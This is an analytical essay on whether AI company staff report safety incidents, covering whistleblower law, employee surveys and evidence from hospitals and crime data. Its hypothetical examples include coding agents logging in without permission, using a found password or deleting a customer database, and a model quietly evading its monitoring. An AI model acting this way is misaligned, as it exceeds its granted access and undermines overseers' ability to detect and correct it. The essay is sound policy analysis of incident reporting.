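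The evidence that this has happened is weak. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is also a party to the dispute, and people who aren't afraid have little reason to contact him about it. Current staff have said very little in public, which could mean either that they are afraid or that they are following the company's usual practice on personnel matters. OpenAI could provide better evidence by releasing the number of concerns raised through each channel before and after October, although a fall could also mean fewer incidents.

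Employees of AI companies do voice some concerns publicly. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and Wang roughly guessed that they made up 8–10% of the workforce at those companies. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. An opinion about the pace of AI development reveals no confidential information, but a useful incident report usually has to include details covered by confidentiality rules, such as which model did what on which system. Open debate about AI risk at a company is therefore weak evidence that its staff report incidents.

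### The legal view, and what changed by December

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one.

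Bullock's view is a lawyer's posted opinion, not a ruling, and he said he didn't yet know what the researchers had shared or with whom. The researchers' defence is also narrower than a claim to whistleblower status. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes the letter in which they deny that they "engaged with external parties outside the mandates of our jobs", which would mean the company had authorised the contact. If Bullock is right, an employee who wants legal protection should report an incident internally or to a regulator, even when an independent evaluator would understand it better. This most affects concerns that are technical, uncertain and not clearly illegal, because an outside expert is a natural person to ask about them.

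On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms show how such an arrangement can keep employee reports from being published. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

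The terms also affect who can speak to Apollo. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, describes a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. For an employee who isn't on the list, *d* is therefore close to 1 whatever precautions she takes. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

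Both rules have a plausible purpose, since OpenAI has secrets to protect and a rumour from a single employee can be wrong. But the incidents they exclude won't be a random sample. Apollo may be able to confirm from logs that a coding agent logged in somewhere without permission. It would struggle to confirm that a manager talked a researcher out of writing a memo, because her word is the only evidence. Apollo's public reports are therefore likely to contain too few incidents of this second kind, unless it mentions each refusal to attest, which would at least let readers count the refusals.

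When Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access", it said that employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of models). A clear rule like this leaves employees with less guesswork about what they can share. But because it excludes architectures, METR may not hear about an engineer's worry that a new design will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The dismissed researchers had been raising that same concern at OpenAI.

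California sued OpenAI in November as well. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the count doesn't show how many of the incidents employees had reported. If the case makes internal records public, they could show who knew about each incident and whether that person told anyone.

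### What surveys of AI workers can measure

AIWI has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The survey asks which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how the company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI says it records no IP addresses and sets no cookies, and it advises people to use a personal device. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey.

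Anonymity makes it harder to keep impostors out. AIWI plans to recruit through trusted routes, ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and remove responses that contradict each other. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but the same page advertises "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a frightened employee who notices them could easily decide not to take part.

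In June 2026, AIWI was still promising a report on the survey and had given no figures on the survey page. AIWI won't compare companies, which removes one motive to flatter or smear an employer but means the survey can't show where silence is worst. Questions about barriers also can't show how likely employees are to report an incident. Estimating that would require asking respondents how many incidents they saw in a fixed period and how many they reported.

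AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders. It found that a large share did not know about or did not understand their company's internal whistleblowing system, and that staff suspected a report would be ineffective or even a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Milliken and colleagues likewise found that informal penalties worried people more than formal ones. A former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone attended training on the whistleblowing process, which could make even learning how to report risky.

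The interviews are useful for identifying reasons for silence but not for estimating how common it is. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation probably trust their employer less than their colleagues do. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* says that every insider the organisation had spoken to supported publishing whistleblowing policies. The idea may be popular, but a sample of like-minded people would also produce unanimous support.

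*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), published in October 2026, makes a much larger claim. It reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The sampling method and the number of respondents aren't known, so "AI workers" could mean safety researchers at large developers or anyone who uses AI in their job.

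Even with a perfect sample, the headline figure would not show what share of safety concerns went unreported. The question covered capability and accuracy as well as safety, and someone who says nothing in a meeting may write to their manager later. It also counted people rather than concerns. Suppose that 100 workers each had 10 concerns, and that the 54% refers to all respondents. Then 18 people never stayed silent, 28 did so once, and 54 did so between 2 and 10 times. Together they would have held back between 28 + 54 × 2 = 136 and 28 + 54 × 10 = 568 of their 1,000 concerns, or roughly 14% to 57%.

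Surveys about silence have a further problem, because the habit they measure can affect who responds. Let *q* be the true share of employees who have stayed silent about an incident, *s* the share of these people who answer the survey, and *o* the share of everyone else who answers. The survey will find

observed share = *qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*o*).

Suppose the true share of silent employees is 40%. If they fear that their employer will trace their answers, 10% of them might respond compared with 30% of their colleagues, and the survey would find a share of 18%. If instead they are angry and want someone to know, 30% of them might respond compared with 5% of their contented colleagues, and the survey would find 80%. The same workplace could therefore look much better or much worse than it is. The bias disappears only if silent employees and their colleagues respond at the same rate, which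 a large number of responses doesn't ensure.

Both kinds of bias could affect AIWI's survey. Its safeguards should raise *s* among frightened people, while its reputation for supporting whistleblowers may attract people with grievances. It is open to current employees, so it may miss people who resigned over something they never reported. No survey of this sort will pick up an engineer who mistook an unauthorised login for an ordinary bug, because she never knew there was anything to report.

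### What the companies' policies leave out

Employees can learn from a company's reporting policy what the company regards as reportable and whom it promises to protect. AIWI tracks six companies and rates only OpenAI's policy as fully public. Anthropic has published a narrower policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also discloses that it has an internal whistleblowing policy, but an employee can't tell from the published document what protection she has if she reports something that doesn't break those rules.

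In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI and xAI described their whistleblowing policies, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, declined to answer the questions about them.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Current employees, contractors, self-employed workers | Current employees |
| Recipients of reports | Board, compliance, legal, HR, an outside party, regulators | HR, regulators |
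| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | No |
| Investigation without management's approval | Yes | No |
| Breaches of the company's safety framework | Covered | Not listed |
| Misleading outsiders about AI | Not listed | Covered |
| Deadlines for replies | None | None |

These are the companies' own answers about their written rules, and some are out of date. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel since January 2026, so xAI should have added one. Still, the differences suggest where problems went unreported in 2025. xAI did not promise protection to a contractor who tested a model and saw it produce something dangerous. An employee could complain to HR about senior managers, but an investigation needed management's approval, so she might reasonably have thought there was almost no chance of action.

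xAI's list of prohibited reprisals also omitted exclusion from meetings and harassment. OpenAI said that its policy prohibited both. These are close to the subtle consequences that AIWI's respondent expected, so xAI's policy offered least reassurance against the kind of reprisal that employees may fear most.

OpenAI replaced its 3-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy now lists AI safety concerns as a separate category, including unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). That should help staff recognise an incident as reportable. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within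 30 days, which should make reporting feel less futile.

The largest remaining gap concerns reports about senior leaders. AIWI found no separate route for complaints about them, no appeal for employees who disagree with the outcome, and no clear statement that employees could enforce the promise of protection in court. It expects that well-informed insiders may avoid using the channel to report concerns about senior leadership or catastrophic risks. AIWI assessed the document, not how OpenAI applies it, so the practice may be better or worse.

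AIWI also warns employees that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. To judge from this whether internal reporting is riskier, employees would also need to know how many people report internally. If 90% of all whistleblowers did so and faced the same risk as external reporters, they would make up 90% of the cases anyway. AIWI itself cites figures showing that three quarters of the people who won awards from the US financial regulator had first tried to raise the matter internally. AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious, which is sensible for the individual but adds to *c*, the effort of reporting, and may delay or prevent some reports.

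### Who the law protects, and for which reports

Legal protection depends on who is reporting, what the report is about and who receives it. The three main sets of rules for AI employees differ on these points.

| | People covered | Reports covered | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
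| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees; probably contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Internal channels and the federal government |

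SB 53's special protection covers only staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who comes across a problem by chance may not qualify. Covered staff are protected when they report either a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, or a breach of SB 53 itself. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for catastrophic risk but leave out the second ground. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, a broken promise in a framework can be reportable even if nobody can show that it created a catastrophic risk.

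OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict which employees can use its anonymous channel for SB 53 concerns, so AIWI thinks the company may treat all of its staff as covered, which would go further than the law requires. An employee who relied on the policy rather than the law might have a weaker case in court. Staff whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still use ordinary whistleblower law, but Sayidali and colleagues note that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

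The EU rules cover many more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements, and the directive protects anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It also protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the act or conduct that defeats its purpose, so someone who reports a serious risk that the act doesn't address isn't covered. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and it would probably give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

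The proposed federal act would protect reports about "substantial and specific" dangers even when they are not illegal. This would address one of the complaints in the Right to Warn letter. Accounts differ on whether the act covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) includes them, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute their inclusion to a version that senators proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

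Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the Democratic sponsor of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was reworking it to expand safety incident reporting. If the reporting duty falls on companies, their reports will still depend partly on employees speaking up.

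The engineer whose coding agent logs in to a system without permission probably has no special protection under any of these three definitions, because she may not be a covered employee in California, the event is far from catastrophic, and it may break no AI law. A report about the dropped pathogen test has the best chance of protection. SB 53 would cover the person who ran such tests, and dropping one could breach the company's published framework or, if the model is on sale in the EU, a duty to evaluate it under the AI Act. For the researcher with the discouraged memo, protection depends on how dangerous the monitoring gap is, which is what she hoped someone would investigate.

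If legal protection affects who speaks, reports from safety specialists about clear breaches and extreme dangers should be over-represented, while near misses, early suspicions and problems seen by product staff and contractors should be missing. For example, if legally protected safety staff see 30 of 100 incidents and report 60% of them, and everyone else sees the other 70 and reports 30%, the company receives 18 reports from safety staff and 21 from everyone else. Safety staff then supply 46% of the reports after seeing 30% of the incidents, so problems found in planned safety tests will look more common than they are, and problems in everyday use will look less common.

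This prediction needs testing before anyone relies on it. Engineers file bugs and ask awkward questions every day without thinking about whistleblower law, whose definitions matter only for reports that feel risky. AIWI's interviews also suggest that many insiders don't know their own company's policy, let alone the wording of a statute. If so, the legal boundary would affect reports mainly through companies' training and reporting forms. A company could test the prediction by asking product engineers and safety staff about the same recent incidents and comparing how many each group saw with how many it reported.

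## Whether the most serious incidents are the ones left out

If staff report only a tenth of a company's serious incidents but half of its minor ones, the company will look safer than it is. Fear of reprisal could produce this pattern, but inferring from the dismissals at OpenAI that it has would be an assumption.

1. Serious incidents implicate more powerful people, or put more money at risk, than minor ones do.
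2. The reprisal that an employee expects therefore grows with severity.
3. Employees who expect a heavier reprisal report less often.
4. The moral motive to speak doesn't grow enough to make up the difference.
5. Nothing else brings the incident to light.

If the first four hold, employees report a smaller share of serious incidents than of minor ones. The fifth determines whether the serious incidents they leave out stay hidden from everyone or are missing only from employee reports.

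### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of some incidents, such as a failed safety test, which can delay a valuable release and so involve the senior people who decide about releases. But the severity of an incident can change without changing who is to blame. When the coding agent finds a password, the event is serious if the password works and a near miss if it has expired, but the same engineer set the task in both cases. Likewise, the manager who dropped the pathogen test is implicated even if the model turns out to be harmless.

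There is little evidence that reprisal grows with severity. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, a study of management accountants and financial fraud, found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and the retaliation people had experienced for reporting it, although the type was related to how serious they thought the issue was. This contradicted earlier research. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people, and suggested that the context of a case might predict retaliation best. Neither result rules out a link between severity and reprisal, because only people who report can suffer retaliation for it. If the most severe threats kept employees from reporting, their cases aren't in the data.

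The third premise has the most support, which comes from the interviews and surveys described earlier of employees who stayed silent. However, even the threat of severe reprisal does little to deter reporting if nobody can tell who reported.

Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 whistleblower cases, even though 57–67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The dataset is drawn from notable cases and omits people who stayed silent, so it can't show whether conscience usually outweighs fear. Suppose 40% of witnesses have a strong moral motive and half of them report, while only 5% of the other witnesses do. Out of 100 witnesses, 20 with the motive and 3 without it would report. The motive would then appear in 87% of whistleblowers, even though half of the witnesses who had it stayed silent.

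The dataset can't show the effect of severity either, since lists of famous cases contain few minor incidents to compare with the serious ones. It does show that serious misconduct can last for years. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of the cases, and where the end date was known, it typically lasted about three years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, so witnesses weren't necessarily silent for all that time.

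An employee who objects to wrongdoing can also resign. Casal and Bogui, in *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, surveyed 330 management accountants and found that the intention to leave rose with the seriousness of the wrongdoing and with expected retaliation. The intention to stay and report rose with the expected effectiveness of reporting. If AI staff react the same way, a serious incident could lead its witnesses to leave the company before they report it, especially where earlier reports had no effect.

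The fifth premise sometimes fails, because the public can learn about a serious incident that is missing from the company's own reporting system. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them, 16 of which reached the public through anonymous disclosures to journalists. Such disclosures also carry risks. One of the 16 cases, from February 2026, concerns OpenAI's security team. Insiders said the team had used a custom version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and email to work out who could have leaked material to the press.

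### Why serious incidents may be easier to report

Suppose a coding agent deletes a database that customers depend on. Alerts go off, engineers from several teams join the repair, and customers demand an explanation. The engineer who saw the agent do it has little to gain from silence, since an investigator will probably read the logs and may ask why she said nothing. Under the rule for the decision to report, silence has no negative consequences for the employee, but here it could harm her more than speaking would. The event is also clearly an incident, and she has a stronger moral reason to speak because customers have suffered.

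Having more witnesses can offset much of the effect of fear on whether an incident gets reported. If five witnesses to a serious incident each have only a 10% chance of reporting it and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A minor incident with a single witness would be equally likely to be reported if that witness had a 41% chance of reporting it. For five real colleagues, the chance of at least one report is probably lower than 41%, because they don't decide independently.

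This argument is strong for incidents that are both serious and conspicuous, but much weaker when a model quietly evades its monitoring, because such an incident may have one witness and cause no disruption that anyone has to explain.

### When the direction changes

The benefit of reporting an incident and the expected downsides, including reprisal, probably both rise with its severity. Employees report a larger share of serious incidents than of minor ones if the benefit rises more, and a smaller share if the downsides do.

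The figures below are invented, with benefits and costs measured in days' pay. Employees differ, so half of them are assumed to report when the benefit and cost of reporting are equal. That share rises by two percentage points for each day's pay by which the benefit exceeds the cost, and falls at the same rate when the cost is greater. The company has 80 minor incidents and 20 serious ones, each with one witness.

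| Incident | Benefit of speaking | Expected cost | Share that staff report | Serious share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 15 | 40% | n/a |
| Serious, benefit grows more | 40 | 30 | 70% | 30% |
| Serious, both double | 20 | 30 | 30% | 16% |
| Serious, cost grows more | 20 | 40 | 10% | 6% |

The true serious share is 20%. Reports overstate it if the benefit of reporting grows more than the cost, and understate it if the cost grows more. When both double, reporting still falls because the cost was already 5 days' pay higher than the benefit, and doubling both widens the gap to 10. So at a company where staff are already reluctant to report small things, fear can keep serious incidents from being reported even if it grows no faster, in percentage terms, than the benefit.

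The likelihood that staff report an incident could rise with its severity up to a point and then fall. The reprisal they expect might increase slowly with severity, then jump once an incident is bad enough to delay a release. In that case, staff would report moderately serious incidents most often, and the reports would include too few trivial incidents and too few of the worst ones.

Anonymity can shrink the bias as well as raise the number of reports. Suppose that in the last row, expected reprisal accounts for 38 of the 40 days' pay and the effort of reporting accounts for the other 2. Halving the chance of identification cuts the cost to 21 days' pay, and the share of serious incidents that staff report rises from 10% to 48%. For minor incidents, if reprisal accounts for 13 of the 15 days' pay, the cost falls to 8.5 and the share reported rises from 40% to 53%. The gap between minor and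 serious incidents shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5, provided that anonymity doesn't make action on a report less likely. If reports of serious incidents rise much more than reports of minor ones after a company opens an anonymous channel, and the incidents themselves haven't changed, fear was probably keeping staff from reporting the serious ones.

### Reporting rates by severity

The best direct comparison comes from American hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, used a random sample of patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Physicians had identified 302 harmful events from the patients' medical records. Investigators asked the hospitals whether staff had entered each event in an incident reporting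 system and received answers about 293. Staff had reported 40 of these, or 14%.

Severity made almost no difference to how often staff reported events. They reported 12.9% of the 124 events that had at least prolonged a patient's stay and 14.2% of the 169 that had caused only temporary harm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.74). A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the true reporting rate for the serious events anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than the rate for the others, so the study rules out a large effect of severity but not a moderate one.

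In the study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The unreported events included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners. Staff therefore don't always report even the worst outcomes, but these figures don't show that they report them less often than mild ones. Two out of 18 is 11%, close to the overall rate, and with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. The hospitals also answered about two years after the events, and the investigators warned that some may have lost records or worried about liability. If hospitals held back reports on the worst cases in particular, the true reporting rate for those cases would be higher than 11%.

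The evidence from doctors' reports of harmful drug reactions is more mixed. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with the reactions found by intensive data collection. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. In five studies of general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions but 80% for serious ones. If doctors report 20% of serious reactions but 5% of all reactions, serious reactions make up about four times as large a share of reports as of actual reactions. In five hospital studies, however, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

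Health professionals commonly believe that only serious reactions need reporting, which could explain the pattern in general practice. Deaths may be even harder to overlook. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared UK reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction between 1996 and 2000. Depending on the type of reaction, the number of reports was 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. For fatal reactions the range was 7% to 168%, so deaths appeared to be less underreported. Figures above 100% mean that the hospital records were incomplete or counted something slightly different, so the comparison is approximate.

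Crime surveys ask people what crimes they suffered and whether the police found out. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the following US figures.

| Crime | Share reported to police, 2023 | Share reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |
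| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

The police hear about a larger share of aggravated assaults than of simple ones, and of stolen vehicles than of other thefts. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, 75% of violent crimes involving a firearm were reported to police. Severity is one possible reason, but insurers also usually want a police report for a stolen car, and the figures include reports by witnesses and officials as well as victims. Sexual assault is among the most serious of these crimes, yet its reported share averaged 35% over the two years, compared with 58% for robbery and 41% for simple assault. The large swings from one year to the next are partly noise, because the 2024 figures come from about half of the usual sample.

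Research on whistleblowing is the closest to an AI employee's situation because it studies people who report on their own organisation. Fischer et al. (2024) review this research in *The role of personality in whistleblowing* and say that whistleblowing rates increase with the severity of the wrongdoing. However, people who have reported something may remember it as more serious because they reported it, which would create this relationship even if severity had no effect on their decision.

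Other studies ask people what they would do in an imagined case, where it is easy to promise to report a grave danger. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that personal characteristics, context and features of the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. A survey that asks AI staff whether they would report a dangerous model would therefore probably exaggerate the effect of severity. Oelrich notes in *Intention without action* (2021) that researchers often repeat the worry that intentions may not match actions, but have done little to test it since 2005.

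Across these settings, the probability of reporting an incident usually rises with severity or stays about the same, and no comparison shows a clear general fall. This counts against assuming that AI staff hide the worst incidents, but less strongly than the number of studies suggests, because the studies mostly cover situations where severity raises the motive to report and has little effect on reprisal at work. For example, a family doctor who reports a drug reaction isn't accusing her employer, and a crime victim usually has no manager to fear. If reprisal at an AI company grows steeply with severity, its staff could still be less likely to report the most serious incidents.

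### Who would take the blame

An employee deciding whether to report an incident considers who will get in trouble as well as how severe it was. Equally severe incidents can differ greatly in who would get in trouble, so severity may be the wrong way to predict which ones go unreported.

| Incident | Who would take the blame | Evidence other than a report | Likely reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
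| A model malfunction that nobody caused | Nobody in particular | System logs, complaints from users | Nobody notices it or thinks it reportable |
| An employee's own mistake | The witness herself | Often very little if she corrects it quickly | Embarrassment, or a feeling that the matter is closed |
| A management decision to skip a test | Her manager | A missing test result | Fear of reprisal, and doubt that anyone senior will act |

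If blame were all that mattered, staff would report malfunctions most often and management decisions least often. The evidence supports this only in part.

Malfunctions can go unreported even though reporting them is safe. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked hospital administrators why staff hadn't reported particular events, the most common explanation, covering 12% of all events, was that no perceptible error had caused them. Staff seemed to think that incident reports were only for mistakes. An engineer might likewise not report a model's strange behavior if nobody had done anything wrong. Doctors also leave most drug reactions unreported, although a reaction to a correctly prescribed drug is rarely the fault of anyone at the surgery.

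The chemical plant diary described earlier supports the prediction for employees' own mistakes, but it doesn't support fear or shame as the reason, since none of the operators mentioned either. People do sometimes report wrongdoing they took part in. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's dataset were complicit, though the dataset can't show how many complicit people kept quiet.

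A management decision to skip a test should be the hardest kind of incident to report internally, because the person who would be blamed has power over the witness and can probably guess who spoke. AIWI's published AI cases are consistent with this. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions of models instead of the released ones. AIWI judged that internal channels were absent, inadequate or part of the problem in each of the 16 anonymous cases. It worked from public sources and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. It also chose only cases that were already public, which show that staff sometimes take management decisions to the press but not how often staff report them internally.

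Being close to a wrongdoer doesn't always keep people from reporting them. The 2005 meta-analysis unexpectedly found that people felt more willing to report someone they were close to. In the 2024 crime survey, the police learned of 65% of domestic violence and 51% of violence by strangers. Neither finding settles whether employees would report a colleague or a boss, because people who say they are willing to report may not do so, and domestic violence differs from a dispute at work in too many ways. A manager's power over a witness is probably a better predictor of whether the witness will report than how close they are.

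### Predicting by type of incident

The hospital study gives the clearest reason to predict reporting from an event's type rather than its severity. The probability of reporting differed by about one percentage point between serious and temporary harm, but ranged from 0% to 100% across types of event. Staff reported all 5 falls that injured a patient, 1 of 17 events related to catheters, none of the 5 blood clots in the deep veins or lungs, and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid.

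With 48 narrow categories, some extreme results would appear by chance. If staff reported every type of event with a probability of 13.7%, a category of 24 events would have about a 3% chance of having none reported, so that result isn't remarkable on its own. But the chance of all 5 falls being reported would be about 1 in 20,000, so that result is very unlikely to be luck, even with 48 categories.

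The study can't show that blame caused the difference. Blame is a possible explanation because a fall may not be anyone's fault, whereas excess fluid comes from treatment that staff gave. In one example the investigators reproduced, a patient whom staff had repeatedly helped to the bathroom got up alone and fell. But a fall also happens at a particular moment, and hospitals often train staff to report falls. Administrators worried that underreporting could draw resources towards events that are easy to identify, such as falls, and away from complex ones that develop over time, such as blood clots. The accountants in *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* also reported some types of wrongdoing more readily than others, although the retaliation people experienced didn't differ by type. This again suggests that something other than reprisal affected what people reported.

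An incident's type also predicts reporting more reliably than its severity does, because companies have different mixes of incidents. Suppose staff everywhere report 50% of malfunctions and 10% of management decisions, whatever the severity. At one company, management decisions make up 60% of serious incidents and 10% of minor ones, and malfunctions make up the rest. Its staff report 26% of serious incidents (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%) and 46% of minor ones. At another company, management decisions make up 10% of serious incidents and 40% of minor ones, so staff report 46% of serious incidents and 34% of minor ones. A comparison by severity would show opposite biases at the two companies, even though employees at both report each type of incident at the same rate.

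The evidence therefore supports predicting the direction of the bias from the type of incident rather than its severity. The important features are blame, whether the incident is sudden and visible, and whether staff have learned that such events are reportable. At an AI company, internal reports probably overstate the share of conspicuous malfunctions, such as a deleted database, and understate the share of corrected mistakes, slowly developing problems and decisions to skip a test. The prediction about skipped tests has the least evidence because it rests on the theory of reprisal and a selected set of public cases.

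Analysts can reasonably expect staff to report serious incidents at least as often as minor ones of the same type, unless there is specific evidence that reprisal rises sharply with severity. An analyst who has only severity ratings should therefore try to find out what kind of event each report describes before deciding whether the severity figures are too high or too low.

The reporting channel also affects which incidents are left out. A journalist has little interest in an engineer's quickly corrected mistake but may be very interested in a manager who cancelled a safety test. Management decisions could therefore be underrepresented in a company's internal reports and overrepresented in press stories about the same company. Combining the two sources wouldn't cancel out the biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

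## What a low, high or changing number of reports means

If a company's staff reported 30 incidents last year and 48 this year, the company may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report. These explanations call for opposite reactions from the board, but an analyst can't tell them apart from the count alone, even knowing which types of incident tend to go unreported.

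The number of reported incidents *R* is the number of incidents *N* times the average probability *p* that an incident is reported, as in the earlier example of company A. Each incident counts once, even if several people report it.

| | Incidents | Average reporting probability | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| This year, if the company became safer | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |
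| This year, if it became more dangerous | 160 | 0.3 | 48 |

In the second row, incidents fall by a fifth but the share that staff report doubles, so the number of reports rises by 60% (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). The number of reports also rises by 60% in the third row, where staff report the same share as before and incidents rise by 60%.

The average reporting rate can also change when staff are no more or less willing to report. Suppose staff always report half of malfunctions and a tenth of management decisions to skip a test. A company with 50 of each would receive 30 reports. If it had 90 malfunctions and 10 skipped tests the next year, it would receive 46. The number of reports would rise by more than half, although there were 100 incidents in both years.

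A count of zero is good news only if staff would have reported something had incidents occurred. For example, a company might have had either no incidents or 10, with both equally likely before anyone looks at the reports. If each incident has a 34% chance of being reported, independently of the others, 10 incidents would produce no reports only 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰), so a zero makes it very unlikely that there were 10 incidents. If the chance is 5%, 10 incidents would produce no reports 60% of the time, and a zero lowers the probability that they occurred only from 50% to 37%. When employees are frightened, their decisions about whether to report are far from independent, so a zero is even weaker evidence that there were no incidents.

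### Well-run workplaces with more reports

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that detected drug error rates across eight hospital units were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. Edmondson then asked a second researcher, who was not told her results or hypotheses, to interview and observe the staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said that documenting mistakes was normal and that they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about them.

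Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. This is a strong claim given the tenfold difference in detected rates across the eight units. If all the units had made errors at the same rate, the unit with the lowest detected rate would have disclosed only one error in ten, even if the unit with the highest rate had disclosed all of its errors.

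The true error rates may well have differed, though. A unit that gives many drugs to very sick patients has more chances to make a mistake, and a hospital might put its best nurse managers there. Good leadership and frequent errors would then go together even if every unit reported every error. Eight units are too few to rule this out, and Edmondson had no complete count of errors to check against. She also came up with her explanation after seeing the surprising result, so it helps that the second researcher didn't know about that result.

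Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 37 construction companies with 2,400 workers on the site of a large semiconductor factory. They checked the injury logs that US law required the companies to keep against the injuries reported to an insurance programme that the site's owner controlled. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes the study.

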